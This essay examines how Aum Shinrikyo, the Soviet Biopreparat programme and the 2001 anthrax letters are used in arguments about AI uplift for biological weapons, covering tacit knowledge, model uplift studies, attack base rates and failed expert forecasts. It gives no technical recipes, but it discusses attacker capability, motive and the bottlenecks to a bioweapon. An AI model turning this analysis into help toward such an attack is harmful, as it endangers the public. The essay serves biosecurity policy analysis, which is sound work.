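# How Aum Shinrikyo, Biopreparat and the Anthrax Letters Are Used in Arguments about AI and Biological Weapons

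## The three cases and why they matter to the debate about AI

Three episodes in the history of biological weapons come up often in the debate about artificial intelligence. Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese cult that tried to attack its enemies with germs and toxins in the early 1990s without hurting anyone, and later killed people with a nerve agent. Biopreparat was a nominally civilian Soviet organisation that helped to develop biological weapons for the state from the 1970s until the Soviet Union fell. The anthrax letters were a small number of envelopes posted in the United States in the autumn of 2001, which killed five people. No recorded biological attack has been carried out with the help of an AI system, so writers assessing whether such systems raise the risk have to reason from people who tried without them.

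Both sides of the debate use the same cases. Jonas Sandbrink, a biosecurity researcher, recalled in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) that Aum's chief biologist had failed at an important laboratory step even with written protocols to follow, and suggested that an AI assistant might have helped him complete it. Peter Bergen, writing in 2026 for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, took the same cult as a reason for doubt, because it had "real scientific knowledge and considerable financial resources" and still fell well short of a weapon of mass destruction. Sandbrink's argument fits the warning reading, on which the cases show that willing actors were held back mainly by a lack of expertise, which AI could now supply. Bergen's account of the history fits the barrier reading, on which the cases show that biological weapons are very hard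 to make and use even with money and staff. He also worries that AI may lower the barriers, so both readings can appear in one article.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Shoko Asahara, a partly blind acupuncturist, opened a yoga studio in Tokyo in the mid-1980s, and by 1995 it had grown into a cult with about 10,000 members in Japan. The best account of its biological work comes from interviews that Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, and his colleagues held with senior members, some of them on death row. In *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, Philipp Bleek, who worked on the early stages of Danzig's research, dates the cult's turn to mass violence to 1990, when it spent millions of dollars on a parliamentary election and won hardly any votes. Asahara had long predicted an apocalypse, and after the election he wanted to bring it about.

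In 1990 members released what they took to be botulinum toxin, a bacterial poison, near the Japanese parliament, two US naval bases and Narita airport. In 1993 they turned to anthrax bacteria, which they released from a cult building in a residential part of Tokyo and later from a truck. Neighbours complained about the smell and the police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the cult's arrests in 1995. Bleek found no sign that any of this harmed a human being. (Analysts still argue over how much of the failure was bungling and how much was the difficulty of the work.)

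The deaths came from sarin, a manufactured chemical that contains no living organism. Zanders (1999), in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*, counts three releases within a year. An attempt on the leader of a rival religious group in March 1994 failed and contaminated the attackers. In June 1994 the cult targeted three judges in the town of Matsumoto. The judges survived, but seven other people died and 600 were injured. The cult attacked the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995.

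Published casualty figures for the Tokyo attack vary. Zanders and Bergen give 13 dead, while Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, gives 14 in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), as does the news site Transformer in *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* (2026). The difference is a woman whom the gas left with severe brain damage. She died in 2020, and many later counts include her. Injury figures vary much more, from Transformer's 50 severely injured to more than 5,500 in Zanders, because they measure different things. The largest totals include nearly everyone who went to hospital, many of them with slight symptoms or none. *Changing patterns in chemical terrorism 1970–2021* gives 7 dead and 500 injured. These figures may come from a mix-up with Matsumoto, where Zanders reports seven deaths, or from a database that enters one attack as several incidents.

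### Biopreparat

The Soviet leadership set up Biopreparat in the early 1970s, at about the time it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans such weapons. From outside, Biopreparat looked like a pharmaceutical company with institutes and factories across the country, and parts of it did make ordinary medicines. It was only one part of the Soviet biological weapons programme. The Ministry of Defence had its own laboratories and production sites, and the health and agriculture ministries and the Academy of Sciences also took part. Careless writers confuse Biopreparat with the whole programme. The 1979 anthrax leak in Sverdlovsk, for example, which killed at least 66 people, came from a military site, not from Biopreparat.

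The staff estimates that people quote come largely from Ken Alibek, who was Biopreparat's deputy head until he left for the United States in 1992. In his memoir *Biohazard* (1999), he wrote that the organisation employed more than 30,000 people at its height and the programme as a whole about 60,000. He was in a position to know, though a defector's round numbers deserve some caution. They also include technicians, support staff and people on civilian work, so the number who understood weapons development must have been much smaller.

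Together these bodies gave the Soviet state working biological weapons, but no one has shown that it used them in war. Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024), in a sceptical article on AI and biological weapons, go further, arguing that no deliberate use of disease has had a major impact on any conflict. In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the programme had continued in breach of the treaty.

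### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, within weeks of the attacks on New York and Washington, somebody posted letters containing anthrax bacteria to American news organisations and two US senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill, making 22 infections in total. Some publications misstate these figures. For example, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017), write of 17 infections with 5 fatalities, which most readers will take to mean that 12 people survived.

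The notes in the envelopes carried slogans such as "Death to America", and Bergen describes how the letters persuaded the White House that terrorists were now using weapons of mass destruction on American soil. But the FBI eventually concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland, was solely responsible. Ivins worked on anthrax vaccines and had authorised access to the bacterium. If the FBI was right, he was an insider, meaning someone who already has professional training and legitimate access to dangerous agents. He killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors had charged him, so no court tested the evidence, and some scientists still doubt it.

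Despite that profile, the letters are still used in arguments about amateurs. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents them as a historical precedent for AI-assisted attacks. It acknowledges that the perpetrator had sophisticated equipment and the knowledge to use it, but raises the concern that people with less equipment or knowledge could carry out a similar attack in future.

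### Explicit knowledge, tacit knowledge and uplift

Much of the disagreement is about the kind of knowledge that the people in these cases had or lacked. Explicit knowledge can be written down, as in a bread recipe or a published laboratory protocol. Tacit knowledge is skill and judgement that a person gains by practice or by working beside others, and that is hard or impossible to put into words. Transformer gives the example that all the biology textbooks on earth will not enable a theatre student to pipette exactly 50 microlitres of liquid without contaminating it.

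The line between tacit and explicit knowledge is less sharp than the terms suggest. Sandbrink's *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* borrows a division of tacit knowledge into three kinds. "Somatic" tacit knowledge is muscle memory, such as that used in pipetting. "Weak" tacit knowledge is the small unrecorded adjustments that a practitioner could describe if asked. "Communal" tacit knowledge arises where several specialisms meet. The weak kind is tacit only because nobody has written it down, so whether AI can supply it is a separate question from whether AI can teach physical skills.

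Uplift is the increase in a person's chance of completing a harmful task when they use an AI system instead of other tools. To take a harmless example, suppose that 100 beginners try to mend a bicycle's gears with a search engine and 20 succeed, while another 100 try with a chatbot and 30 succeed. The uplift is 10 percentage points, or a factor of 1.5. Both figures are calculated from the success rate without the chatbot. Amodei writes that Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 pointed to AI "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. The practical meaning of that depends on the starting likelihood, since tripling a one-in-a-thousand chance raises it only to three in a thousand. Other writers use the word more loosely. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) uses it for the ability to do complex research tasks faster and with less need for human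 expertise. A person could gain a lot of that ability without becoming much more likely to complete a harmful task.

Uplift in the strict sense depends on what was holding the person back, which is why the history matters. If Aum lacked explicit knowledge, chatbots are a serious concern, since explicit knowledge is what they have most of. But a chatbot might have changed little if the group lacked hands-on skill, patience or sensible management.

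AI companies and governments have had to act before anyone settled the question. Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 in 2025 under stricter protections because of its uplift measurements. It also runs classifiers, programs that detect and block answers related to biological weapons, which Amodei says account for close to 5 per cent of the cost of running some models. In 2023 Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, warned that AI could make biological weapons easier to build, and the Biden administration ordered an inquiry into how AI systems might help people make them. Matsakis (2023), in *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic*, noted that people repeatedly cited this danger as a reason for caution about open-source models, which anyone can download and alter.

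Misjudging the importance of tacit knowledge in either direction does harm. If it was the real obstacle, a company learns little about danger from a quiz on biological facts, which the leading models were already passing almost perfectly in 2023, and restrictions built on such quizzes burden honest researchers for a small gain in safety. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has interviewed former weapons scientists from the Soviet and American programmes, told Matsakis that AI cannot replicate the hands-on wisdom of laboratory work. If analysts have overstated the importance of tacit knowledge, a company that relied on it as a barrier would release a dangerous model believing it was safe. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, warn that safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge may create a false sense of security.

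Knowledge may not have been scarce. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in the biological and biomedical sciences every year, as Transformer points out, and almost none of the recipients has ever attacked anyone with a disease. Amodei argues that people with the ability to do so have rarely had the motive, and that the main danger is that AI could give the ability to people who have the motive. Olvera finds the record more reassuring in *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* (2026), which draws on interviews with laboratory practitioners. She writes that diseases are hard to aim and time, so most people who want to do harm choose a bomb or a gun, and AI makes those easier to use as well.

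### How rare such attacks are

Very few terrorist attacks have involved biological agents. The Global Terrorism Database, the University of Maryland's public record of attacks, holds more than 200,000 incidents from 1970 to 2019. *Why COVID probably hasn’t helped bioterrorists, despite fears* (2022), an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, reports that only about 38 of them were biological, and only three of those caused more than one casualty. The longer study behind the article, the Combating Terrorism Center's *Going Viral*, puts the biological share at 0.02 per cent.

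Other counts are higher or lower, mostly because their compilers use different definitions. *From pandemics to preparedness* reports 33 biological attacks for the same fifty years. *Going Viral* also uses a specialised database with 107 bioterrorist incidents, and *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons* finds 123 events with biological agents between 1990 and 2020. Some lists include plots, threats and hoaxes, which can make them several times as long as stricter lists without adding any victims. The number of deaths depends much less on the definition. Of the 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014 in the list that Millett and Snyder-Beattie use, only the anthrax letters killed anyone.

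Biopreparat was a state programme, and Aum Shinrikyo's attack on the Tokyo subway was chemical. The anthrax letters are therefore the only one of the three cases in which someone outside a government programme killed people with a biological agent, though the man the FBI blamed had spent his career in a government laboratory.

The figure of one in 5,000 mostly reflects how seldom anyone tries to make biological weapons, rather than how hard they are to make, because the other 4,999 attackers never tried. A measure of difficulty would have to start from the attempts, which are few and very unlike one another. Besides Aum, there is the Rajneesh cult in Oregon, which contaminated restaurant food with salmonella in 1984 to sway a local election. Zanders reports that 751 people fell ill and nobody died. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Transformer that analysts of cyberattacks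 have a huge sample of successes and failures to learn from. By her count, there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in all of history, which makes it very hard to say whether lack of knowledge is what has kept the number down.

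## The argument that the cases show high barriers

Few writers set out the whole argument for high barriers in one place, but its parts are easy to combine. Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained scientists and a leader who wanted mass death, but its biological attacks hurt nobody. The Soviet Union built working biological weapons, but it needed thousands of specialists and about twenty years. The anthrax letters killed five people, and the FBI blamed an insider with long training. On this view, the obstacle was skill and organisation, which AI systems do not remove because they mainly supply information.

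The historical claims are fairly solid. The argument is weaker on why some of the programmes failed, because the cases differ in much more than skill. Aum had to hide its work from the police, for example, while the Soviet state could protect its own programme. Secrecy, bad leadership or luck could also explain the outcomes. The argument therefore needs evidence from inside the programmes that people with money and instructions got stuck because they lacked skill.

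Milton Leitenberg, a historian of the Soviet programme, describes another failure in *A Review of the Question of Weapons of Mass Destruction (WMD) Terrorism* (2018), al-Qaeda's attempt to obtain a biological weapon in Afghanistan. The organisation gave the work to a Malaysian with a bachelor's degree who had tested blood and urine samples as an army medical technician. It also paid a Pakistani microbiologist to buy supplies in Europe, without success. Leitenberg writes that both al-Qaeda and Aum lacked competent staff, among other things. But al-Qaeda's failure is poor evidence that the work is too hard for qualified people, because the man in charge was not qualified. It fits the warning reading just as well, because the concern there is groups that have the motive but lack the expertise.

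### The "de-skilling" narrative

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a George Mason University researcher who interviewed former weapons scientists, makes the fullest case that skill was the obstacle. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, which the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs had published by August 2026, she traces back to the 1980s a recurring prediction that new technology will "de-skill" biological weapons, meaning that untrained people will be able to make them. Analysts said this of synthetic biology and the gene-editing tool CRISPR, and now they say it of AI. She thinks they go wrong partly because they reason from nuclear weapons, where the hard part is getting scarce material. George Mason University (2024) summarises her view that for biological weapons, acquiring the knowledge is the higher barrier.

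Her first complaint is that analysts equate access to a protocol with the ability to carry it out. Her main evidence comes from the Soviet program, where staff at a second site had extensive instructions but still needed five years to produce an anthrax weapon that colleagues elsewhere had already designed. A protocol also reflects the laboratory where it was written, so anyone using it elsewhere needs the skill to adapt it.

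Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also thinks that analysts who do discuss tacit knowledge define it too narrowly. They often mean only the "weak" kind, unrecorded tips that a chatbot trained on enough text might supply. She argues that individuals also have habits they are unaware of, which they pass on only by working side by side for a long time. Teams know things that no member knows in full, and they lose that knowledge when they break up. Organisations have customs that help people learn from failure or stop them from doing so. No one person can hold all of this, and secret programmes have difficulty building it up because the measures that keep them hidden also hinder learning.

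Many analysts assess only whether a lone actor or small group could design a dangerous organism. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley points out that design is only the beginning of a weapons programme, that later stages need different specialists, and that a failure at any of them can undo the earlier work. Even the American and Soviet programmes sometimes ran into problems they could not solve.

Looking at the whole chain of stages is sound advice, but it does not always lead to a reassuring answer, because small improvements at many stages multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that a project has five stages and an even chance of success at each, so the whole succeeds about 3 times in 100. A tool that made the first stage certain to succeed would raise that to about 6 in 100. A tool that raised the chance at every stage from 50 to 60 per cent would make the overall chance nearly 8 in 100.

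The Soviet evidence may also overstate the barrier to a small attack, because Soviet staff were trying to make weapons in quantity for an army, and a terrorist might settle for something much cruder. It remains good evidence about the barrier to a large attack. Analysts who have issued premature warnings about several technologies deserve less trust about the next one, but each technology has its own abilities, and one of the warnings could still be right.

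Ben Ouagrham-Gormley blames exaggerated assessments for costly and ineffective biosecurity projects after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and she would rather see money go to export controls and to inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention. She writes that the mere prospect of inspectors or police has led the Iraqi, Soviet and Aum programmes to interrupt their work. She says she is not calling AI "benign", but she wants any regulation of it to be based on observation of what working scientists manage to do with AI tools.

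### What practitioners told Olvera

Abi Olvera, of the Golden Gate Institute for AI, came to a similar view by interviewing biosecurity professionals with decades of laboratory experience. They told her that instructions had been available for decades and were not the hard part. Her article *Tacit Knowledge* compares biology with plumbing and surgery, which people learn by failing repeatedly under someone who already knows the work. She uses Aum as her case study and attributes its failure to its specialists' inexperience with the particular steps they were attempting. A reader who had worked with DNA commented that she had somewhat exaggerated the skill most of this work needs, and that Aum was too freakishly incompetent to be a guide to anyone else.

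The interviews are valuable because people who work in laboratories seldom write about these questions in public. Olvera argues that advocacy groups fill the gap and have an incentive to dwell on the worst cases. However, she does not explain in these two articles how she chose her interviewees, and experts who agree that the work is "hard" can still disagree widely about how many people could do it. She asked two experts how many Americans have the means to misuse a viral genome. Matt Sharkey of RAND, a policy research organisation, estimated 6,000 to 10,000 people in universities, while Michael Montague, a biosecurity researcher, estimated 40 to 70. Both started from the number of trained biologists and removed those without the skills or equipment. They differed mainly over how difficult one stage is and whether colleagues would notice.

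### Thorstad on extinction, Peppin on AI models

The philosopher David Thorstad uses this argument against the most extreme forecasts. In *Exaggerating the risks* (2023), he examines the philosopher Toby Ord's claim that engineered pandemics have a 1 in 30 chance of destroying humanity's future by 2100. Ord supports the claim partly with the Soviet programme, mentioning its 9,000 scientists, huge stockpiles and deadly accidents. Thorstad objects that Ord leaves out how far the programme fell short, and quotes a weapons expert who concluded that it never gave the Soviet army anything that would change the outcome of a battle. Ord also presents Aum as a group that wanted to destroy humanity, and asks what will happen when such people are able to cause a pandemic. Thorstad denies that this was Aum's aim, and adds that Ord still has to show that such people will gain that ability.

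Ord had partly answered this in advance. He accepts that biological weapons have killed few people so far, but suggests that the record is too short to generalise from. Deaths may follow a power law, in which a few rare events account for most of the total, so a short record would usually miss the worst of them. Thorstad accepts this point but replies that the most favourable published estimate built on a power law still puts the risk orders of magnitude below Ord's. A commenter objected separately that Ord's figure covers the years to 2100, and that amateur biology in 2023 is a poor guide to amateur biology in 2085.

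Thorstad's criticism of Ord's 1 in 30 estimate is persuasive, because the estimate needs far more support than Ord gives it. The criticism applies much less to smaller attacks. A biological attack that killed ten thousand people would be a disaster but would not threaten humanity's survival, and Thorstad could be right about Ord even if such an attack were likely.

In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) reviewed the studies of AI then available. In the RAND study, 45 people with varied expertise drew up attack plans, some with the internet alone and some with a chatbot as well, and the chatbot groups did not score significantly higher. OpenAI's test of GPT-4 with 50 biology PhDs and 50 undergraduates also found no statistically significant uplift. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3. Peppin and colleagues concluded that existing models posed no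 immediate risk.

That conclusion is now out of date. It concerned models that their makers have since replaced several times, and Amodei describes much larger effects in Anthropic's mid-2025 measurements. It also needed some caution in 2024, because a study of 45 people can easily miss a real effect. Peppin and colleagues acknowledge the small samples. They state that every study using the internet as a baseline found a non-significant increase, although their table marks the significance of Anthropic's result as unclear. The biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific took part in all three of these studies, and its managing director, Rocco Casagrande, told Matsakis in 2023 that his team's tests of Claude and other models had left him concerned.

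The paper's advice on method is more durable. Peppin and colleagues knew of no study that had measured how better access to information affects the later steps towards an attack, and they asked researchers to examine the whole chain. They also mention estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and materials, which they take as a sign of how high the barrier is. But one of their two sources for the figure is testimony by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who warned in its title of the spread of agents "as lethal as nuclear devices". The figure can also be a reason for concern, because 30,000 people would be a large number of potential attackers despite being a tiny share of humanity.

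### The Lugar survey and other failed forecasts

People who think the cases show high barriers can also point to predicted attacks that did not happen. Leitenberg writes that Aum's attacks and the anthrax letters together created the American fear of terrorists with weapons of mass destruction, and that public figures then predicted a mass-casualty attack within five or ten years. One of his examples is *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses*, which Senator Richard Lugar, the Republican chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, published in June 2005. In his introduction, Lugar (2005) relies on the Soviet case and al-Qaeda, and warns of Soviet weapons scientists whose knowledge was "a prized commodity on the black market". He had co-founded the American programme that secured Soviet weapons and gave those scientists peaceful work.

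Lugar sent questionnaires to 132 experts and 85 replied. On average, they put the chance of a major biological terrorist attack with numerous deaths at 19.7 per cent within five years and 32.6 per cent within ten. The medians were lower, at 10 and 20 per cent, because some very high answers raised the averages.

The figure that people remember is a 50 per cent chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years, rising to 70 per cent within ten. None of the experts gave those numbers on the questionnaire, because Lugar did not ask about the combined risk. His report infers them from the separate answers, with the words "as high as", just after warning that the four risks are not independent and that nobody can simply compound them. Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024), in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, could not rebuild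 either figure from the published results. (Compounding the medians anyway gives 48 and 67 per cent, which is close, but may be a coincidence.)

Reports of the survey soon left out the warnings. CBS News reported the 50 per cent figure as the experts' conclusion. An appendix of later citations in Baxter, Booker and Scouras (2024) includes a headline that misreported the 70 per cent figure as the chance of a nuclear terrorist act. Lugar had written that the survey was "not meant to be a scientific poll", yet Booker and colleagues judge 105 of the 119 documents that cite it to be uncritical. Fifteen of those 105 did question the method before using the numbers.

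None of the forecast attacks had happened when Booker and colleagues wrote in 2024. The Syrian government's use of sarin does not count, because the question on chemical weapons concerned terrorists. Booker and colleagues judge the experts' predictions poor, but the evidence against the biological forecast is weaker than this judgement suggests. If each five-year period carried a 19.7 per cent chance of a major biological attack, the chance of three periods in a row without one would still be about 52 per cent. The evidence against the combined forecast is stronger, because at 50 per cent for each period the chance of three without an attack is one in eight. Both calculations assume that the risk stayed constant, which nobody in the survey claimed.

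The experts probably did overestimate the danger, for several possible reasons. Michael Krepon, one of the 85, looked back on the answers in *Experts Predict 2010 Will Be Terrible* (2009), a post on the blog Arms Control Wonk. He quoted the political scientist Richard Betts, who thought that such questions attract people inclined to worry about them. The journalist Carl Bialik suggested in 2005 that arms experts gain prominence and funding when the risk looks greater. Booker and colleagues noticed that about 12 per cent of all answers on attacks fell between 50 and 59 per cent, roughly three times as many as in the brackets on either side. Some respondents may have written 50 because they had no idea.

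Leitenberg is harsher about other warnings from the period. He describes the American government's attack exercises between 1998 and 2005, and two similar exercises by private organisations, as ranging from "very highly exaggerated to hysterical". He applies the same judgement to scenarios that Richard Danzig, whose team later interviewed the Aum prisoners, proposed for the Department of Homeland Security in 2003. He complains that official models assumed an attacker who already had a high-quality weapon, with no discussion of who could have made it.

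These failed predictions are good reason to distrust expert guesses about rare attacks, including guesses about AI, but they don't explain why the attacks didn't happen. Biological weapons may have been too hard to make, or hardly anyone may have tried, and precautions may also have worked. Leitenberg knows of no case in which people or materials from the Soviet biological programme reached terrorists, and Lugar could reasonably have claimed some of the credit for that. The 2005 survey overstated the danger, but it had no question about AI, so it isn't evidence of how dangerous AI will be.

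### Few attempts, and the difference between hard and impossible

The main weakness of this argument is that few groups have tried to make biological weapons. Among terrorist groups, writers describe the failures of Aum and al-Qaeda in the most detail. If each had started with a 40 per cent chance of success, there would still have been a 36 per cent chance that both would fail, so two failures are not enough to show whether the task is nearly impossible or merely difficult.

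Those who think the cases show high barriers have two replies to the objection that there are few cases. First, they argue that a case provides more information than its outcome. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley relies on what Soviet scientists struggled with and for how long, and such details can be strong evidence even when the cases are few. Second, they argue that the shortage of attempts is itself a sign of difficulty, since most people who want to do harm choose an easier weapon.

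That second reply is awkward for the argument because, if difficulty discourages people from trying, a tool that made the work easier could increase the number of attempts as well as the success rate. A tool that only seemed to make the work easier could also increase attempts, though most of the extra ones would presumably fail. Olvera's point that AI also makes other weapons easier to use is a partial answer. It is plausible for people who only want an effective weapon, but less convincing for someone like Asahara, who hoped to bring on an apocalypse.

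High barriers also do not rule out success, since the Soviet Union succeeded and somebody made the anthrax letters. If a hundred groups each had an independent 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 63 per cent. Ord similarly writes that as more people gain access to a technique, the chance grows that one of them means harm. The barrier reading can justify calm about any single group, but the overall risk also depends on how many groups there are, and the three cases contain almost no information about that.

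The more careful writers who make this argument do not rule out a future threat. Olvera writes that none of the difficulties is permanent, and even her most sceptical interviewees expected that AI-guided laboratory robots could eventually make expertise easier to transfer. Peppin and colleagues say it would be "irresponsible" to read their findings as a dismissal of the risk. Leitenberg, who judged the threat very low in 2018, did not believe that anyone could foresee the political climate ten or fifteen years ahead.

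## The argument that the cases are warnings

The more alarming argument from the same history starts with Aum Shinrikyo. The cult wanted to kill large numbers of people and had plenty of money, and the police did not stop its work until 1995. According to this argument, its biological attacks failed because it lacked expertise, and AI systems can supply expertise, so a similar group may succeed in future.

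Few people dispute the steps about motive and money. Thorstad doubts that Aum wanted to destroy humanity, but the argument requires only that it wanted to kill thousands. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, cites an estimate that the cult spent about $60 million, adjusted for inflation, on weapons of mass destruction. The step about expertise is much more contested, and the best evidence on it is what cult members told Danzig's team. The events of the 1990s cannot settle what present and future AI systems can supply.

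The other two cases serve as comparisons that make Aum look like a group lacking only skill, since Biopreparat had thousands of specialists and Ivins had long training. But Biopreparat also had a state to protect it, and Ivins had a government laboratory and authorised access to the bacterium, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of skill from the effect of those advantages.

### Sandbrink's paper and his article for Vox

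Jonas Sandbrink made the argument twice in 2023, once for specialists and once for the public. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* discusses Aum mainly in two short passages about Seiichi Endo, the virologist who led the cult's biological work. One passage says that Endo did not understand a basic point about the toxin the cult wanted to use, which Sandbrink calls "one hypothesised factor" in the cult's failure. He cites *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) by Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, the critic of the "de-skilling" prediction.

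In the other passage, Sandbrink makes the bolder claim that Endo's failure at one laboratory step, although he had the protocols, was "a key reason" why the cult's anthrax work came to nothing. He gives no source there. But he claims only that an AI assistant might have got Endo through that step, and he leaves open how much better chatbots are than search engines at teaching such subjects and how high a barrier tacit knowledge is.

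Sandbrink extends the argument to al-Qaeda, suggesting that a chatbot might have helped the group's "lead scientist", a microbiologist who specialised in food production. This is apparently the man Leitenberg describes as a hired buyer of supplies. If Leitenberg is right, teaching the man more microbiology would have made less difference than Sandbrink implies.

Sandbrink's popular article for the news site Vox opens with the cult's attacks in the summer of 1990. He then asks whether, if Aum had had ChatGPT, people would now remember that summer for possibly the worst bioterrorist attack in history. The article keeps some of the paper's caution, calling the gap in knowledge one possible factor and mentioning other causes. But those caveats undercut the question, because if any of the other causes alone would have stopped the attack, ChatGPT would not have changed the outcome.

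Others repeated the argument with much less caution. The article's headline announced that ChatGPT could make bioterrorism "horrifyingly easy". Editors usually write headlines, but Matsakis attributed the claim to the Oxford researcher himself. Lentzos and colleagues later listed it among the headlines that give an exaggerated impression of what AI can do. The news service Science|Business described Sandbrink's paper as speculating that with an AI assistant the cult "might have been much more successful". This is a larger claim than the paper's, which was that the cult's chief biologist might have completed one step.

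Crook, interviewed for the same news report, thought the danger might come from scientists with doctorates who gain access to fields new to them. He was not worried about schoolchildren. Aum fits his concern well, because Endo had a doctorate and was working partly outside his speciality. Aum is a weaker precedent for the idea that AI could turn an untrained person into a biological attacker.

### Amodei on ability and motive

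Dario Amodei is mainly concerned about untrained people. He told Congress in July 2023 that AI might soon help people cause large-scale destruction, above all through biology. His essay of January 2026 starts from the computer scientist Bill Joy's claim, made 25 years earlier, that new technologies would bring "a surprising and terrible empowerment of extreme individuals". Large-scale destruction takes both motive and ability, and Amodei thinks the two may be negatively correlated, meaning people who have one are less likely than average to have the other. Someone able to release a plague is probably a molecular biologist with a doctorate, a stable temperament, a promising career and a lot to lose. Such a person would need extreme malice, grievance or instability to attempt mass murder.

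Amodei accepts that skilled people sometimes carry out attacks, and says these cases become famous because they are so rare. His examples are Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician who posted bombs for years as the Unabomber; Ivins, who "seems to have orchestrated" the anthrax letters; and Aum, a skilled organisation. None of them used a contagious agent in these attacks, which Amodei puts down to a lack of ability. He fears that AI could remove that barrier by guiding an average person through the work over weeks or months, as technical support would with a computer problem. This would give disturbed loners the ability of trained virologists, who hardly ever share their motive. He adds that AI might also let existing experts do more damage.

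Invented numbers can illustrate this. Suppose that 1 million people in a population of 100 million are able to make a biological weapon, and that one in a million of them wants to use one, compared with one in 100,000 of everybody else. There is then one dangerous person today, and another 990 people would be dangerous if they had the ability. An AI system that gave the ability to a tenth of the unskilled would add 99 dangerous people, raising the total from 1 to 100.

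The negative correlation matters less to this result than Amodei suggests. If skilled people had the motive as often as everyone else, there would be 10 dangerous people today instead of one, but the AI system would still add 99. The correlation helps explain why attacks are rare now, but the number of new attackers depends on how many unskilled people have the motive and how many of them AI can actually enable.

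Little evidence supports the correlation itself. Transformer quotes Steph Batalis as saying that having the skills "doesn't necessarily translate to wanting to use a bioweapon", and the thousands of peaceful biologists who graduate every year support her. But they show only that the motive is rare among skilled people, and it could be just as rare among everyone else. A test would need to compare them with people who lack the skill. Amodei makes no such comparison, though he mentions school shootings as a crime that takes little ability and that people do commit.

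Righetti assumes the opposite in his model. Among people who could make a dangerous virus, he estimates that about 0.3 per million of those with doctorates in laboratory biology would attempt it in a given year, against 0.03 per million of science and engineering graduates. The two writers measure slightly different things, since Righetti counts serious attempts, and some people with a motive may never try because they doubt they could succeed. Even on his assumption, AI would shift the risk towards the less skilled, because science graduates outnumber biologists with doctorates by more than a hundred to one. On the rounded figures in his summary, those biologists account for about 70 per cent of the risk today, but less than a fifth if AI gives strong help.

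In a footnote, Amodei acknowledges that many terrorists are fairly well educated, which seems to count against his argument. He replies that if a successful attack takes great ability, those who succeed must have it, even if able people rarely want to attack anyone. He predicts that if AI removed the need for ability, many less able people with a wish to kill would begin to act on it. The reply works for difficult attacks but less well for shootings and simple bombings, which make up much of terrorism and don't require much education.

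His claim that contagious agents were beyond even the exceptional attackers is also hard to support for two of the three. Kaczynski's bombs and Ivins's letters don't show that either man wanted to start an epidemic and found that he could not. Some of the experts Righetti consulted said that Kaczynski, like Aum, might have sought a virus if modern biology had been easier to use at the time, but they were guessing at his intentions.

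The claim is better supported for Aum. In another footnote, Amodei writes that Endo, whom he mistakenly calls the cult's leader, trained in virology at Kyoto University and tried to produce both anthrax and Ebola. Ebola spreads from person to person, so Endo was trying to make the kind of agent Amodei has in mind. Amodei concludes that as of 1995 even Endo lacked "enough expertise and resources", and that the bar is now much lower.

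Aum is still an awkward precedent for the loner, because it had a trained virologist, other staff, buildings and a fortune, and the loner has none of these. To rescue Aum's programme, an AI system would have had to improve the work of a qualified scientist in a well-funded organisation. It would also have to make up for missing colleagues, money and discipline to make the loner dangerous. The failure of a virologist with Aum's advantages suggests that helping the loner would be considerably harder.

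### Whether attackers would use the ability

Amodei considers several objections and thinks the best is one he has rarely seen raised. Even if AI made a biological attack possible for disturbed people, they might not choose to carry one out. They might well infect themselves, and a disease does not suit the military-style fantasies that many violent people have or easily target particular victims. The work would also take months, and most disturbed people may not have the patience, even with an AI system to guide them.

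He supports the objection by pointing out that serial killing was common in the 1970s and 1980s and mass shootings became more common in the 1990s and 2000s, without any new technology to explain the change. Killers seem to copy earlier killers. This may keep biological attacks rare while there is no famous example to copy, but it would be less reassuring after the first successful attack.

Righetti's evidence gives the objection some support. Almost all the experts he interviewed agreed that hardly anyone wants to start an epidemic. Al-Qaeda and the Islamic State directed their scientists towards weapons that do not spread from person to person, perhaps because an epidemic could kill their own supporters. Other interviewees thought that an attempt might come once in a generation. Righetti also notes that lone attackers may be more willing to kill indiscriminately because they have fewer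 allies to protect.

On patience, Righetti draws on a survey of biosecurity experts and experienced forecasters. They expected about 85 per cent of the science graduates who succeeded in making a virus to have kept at it for at least six months. He infers that an AI system would have a large effect only if it sped beginners up considerably within three to six months, which he regards as a demanding threshold. Good advice spread over a year would mainly help people who were going to persist anyway.

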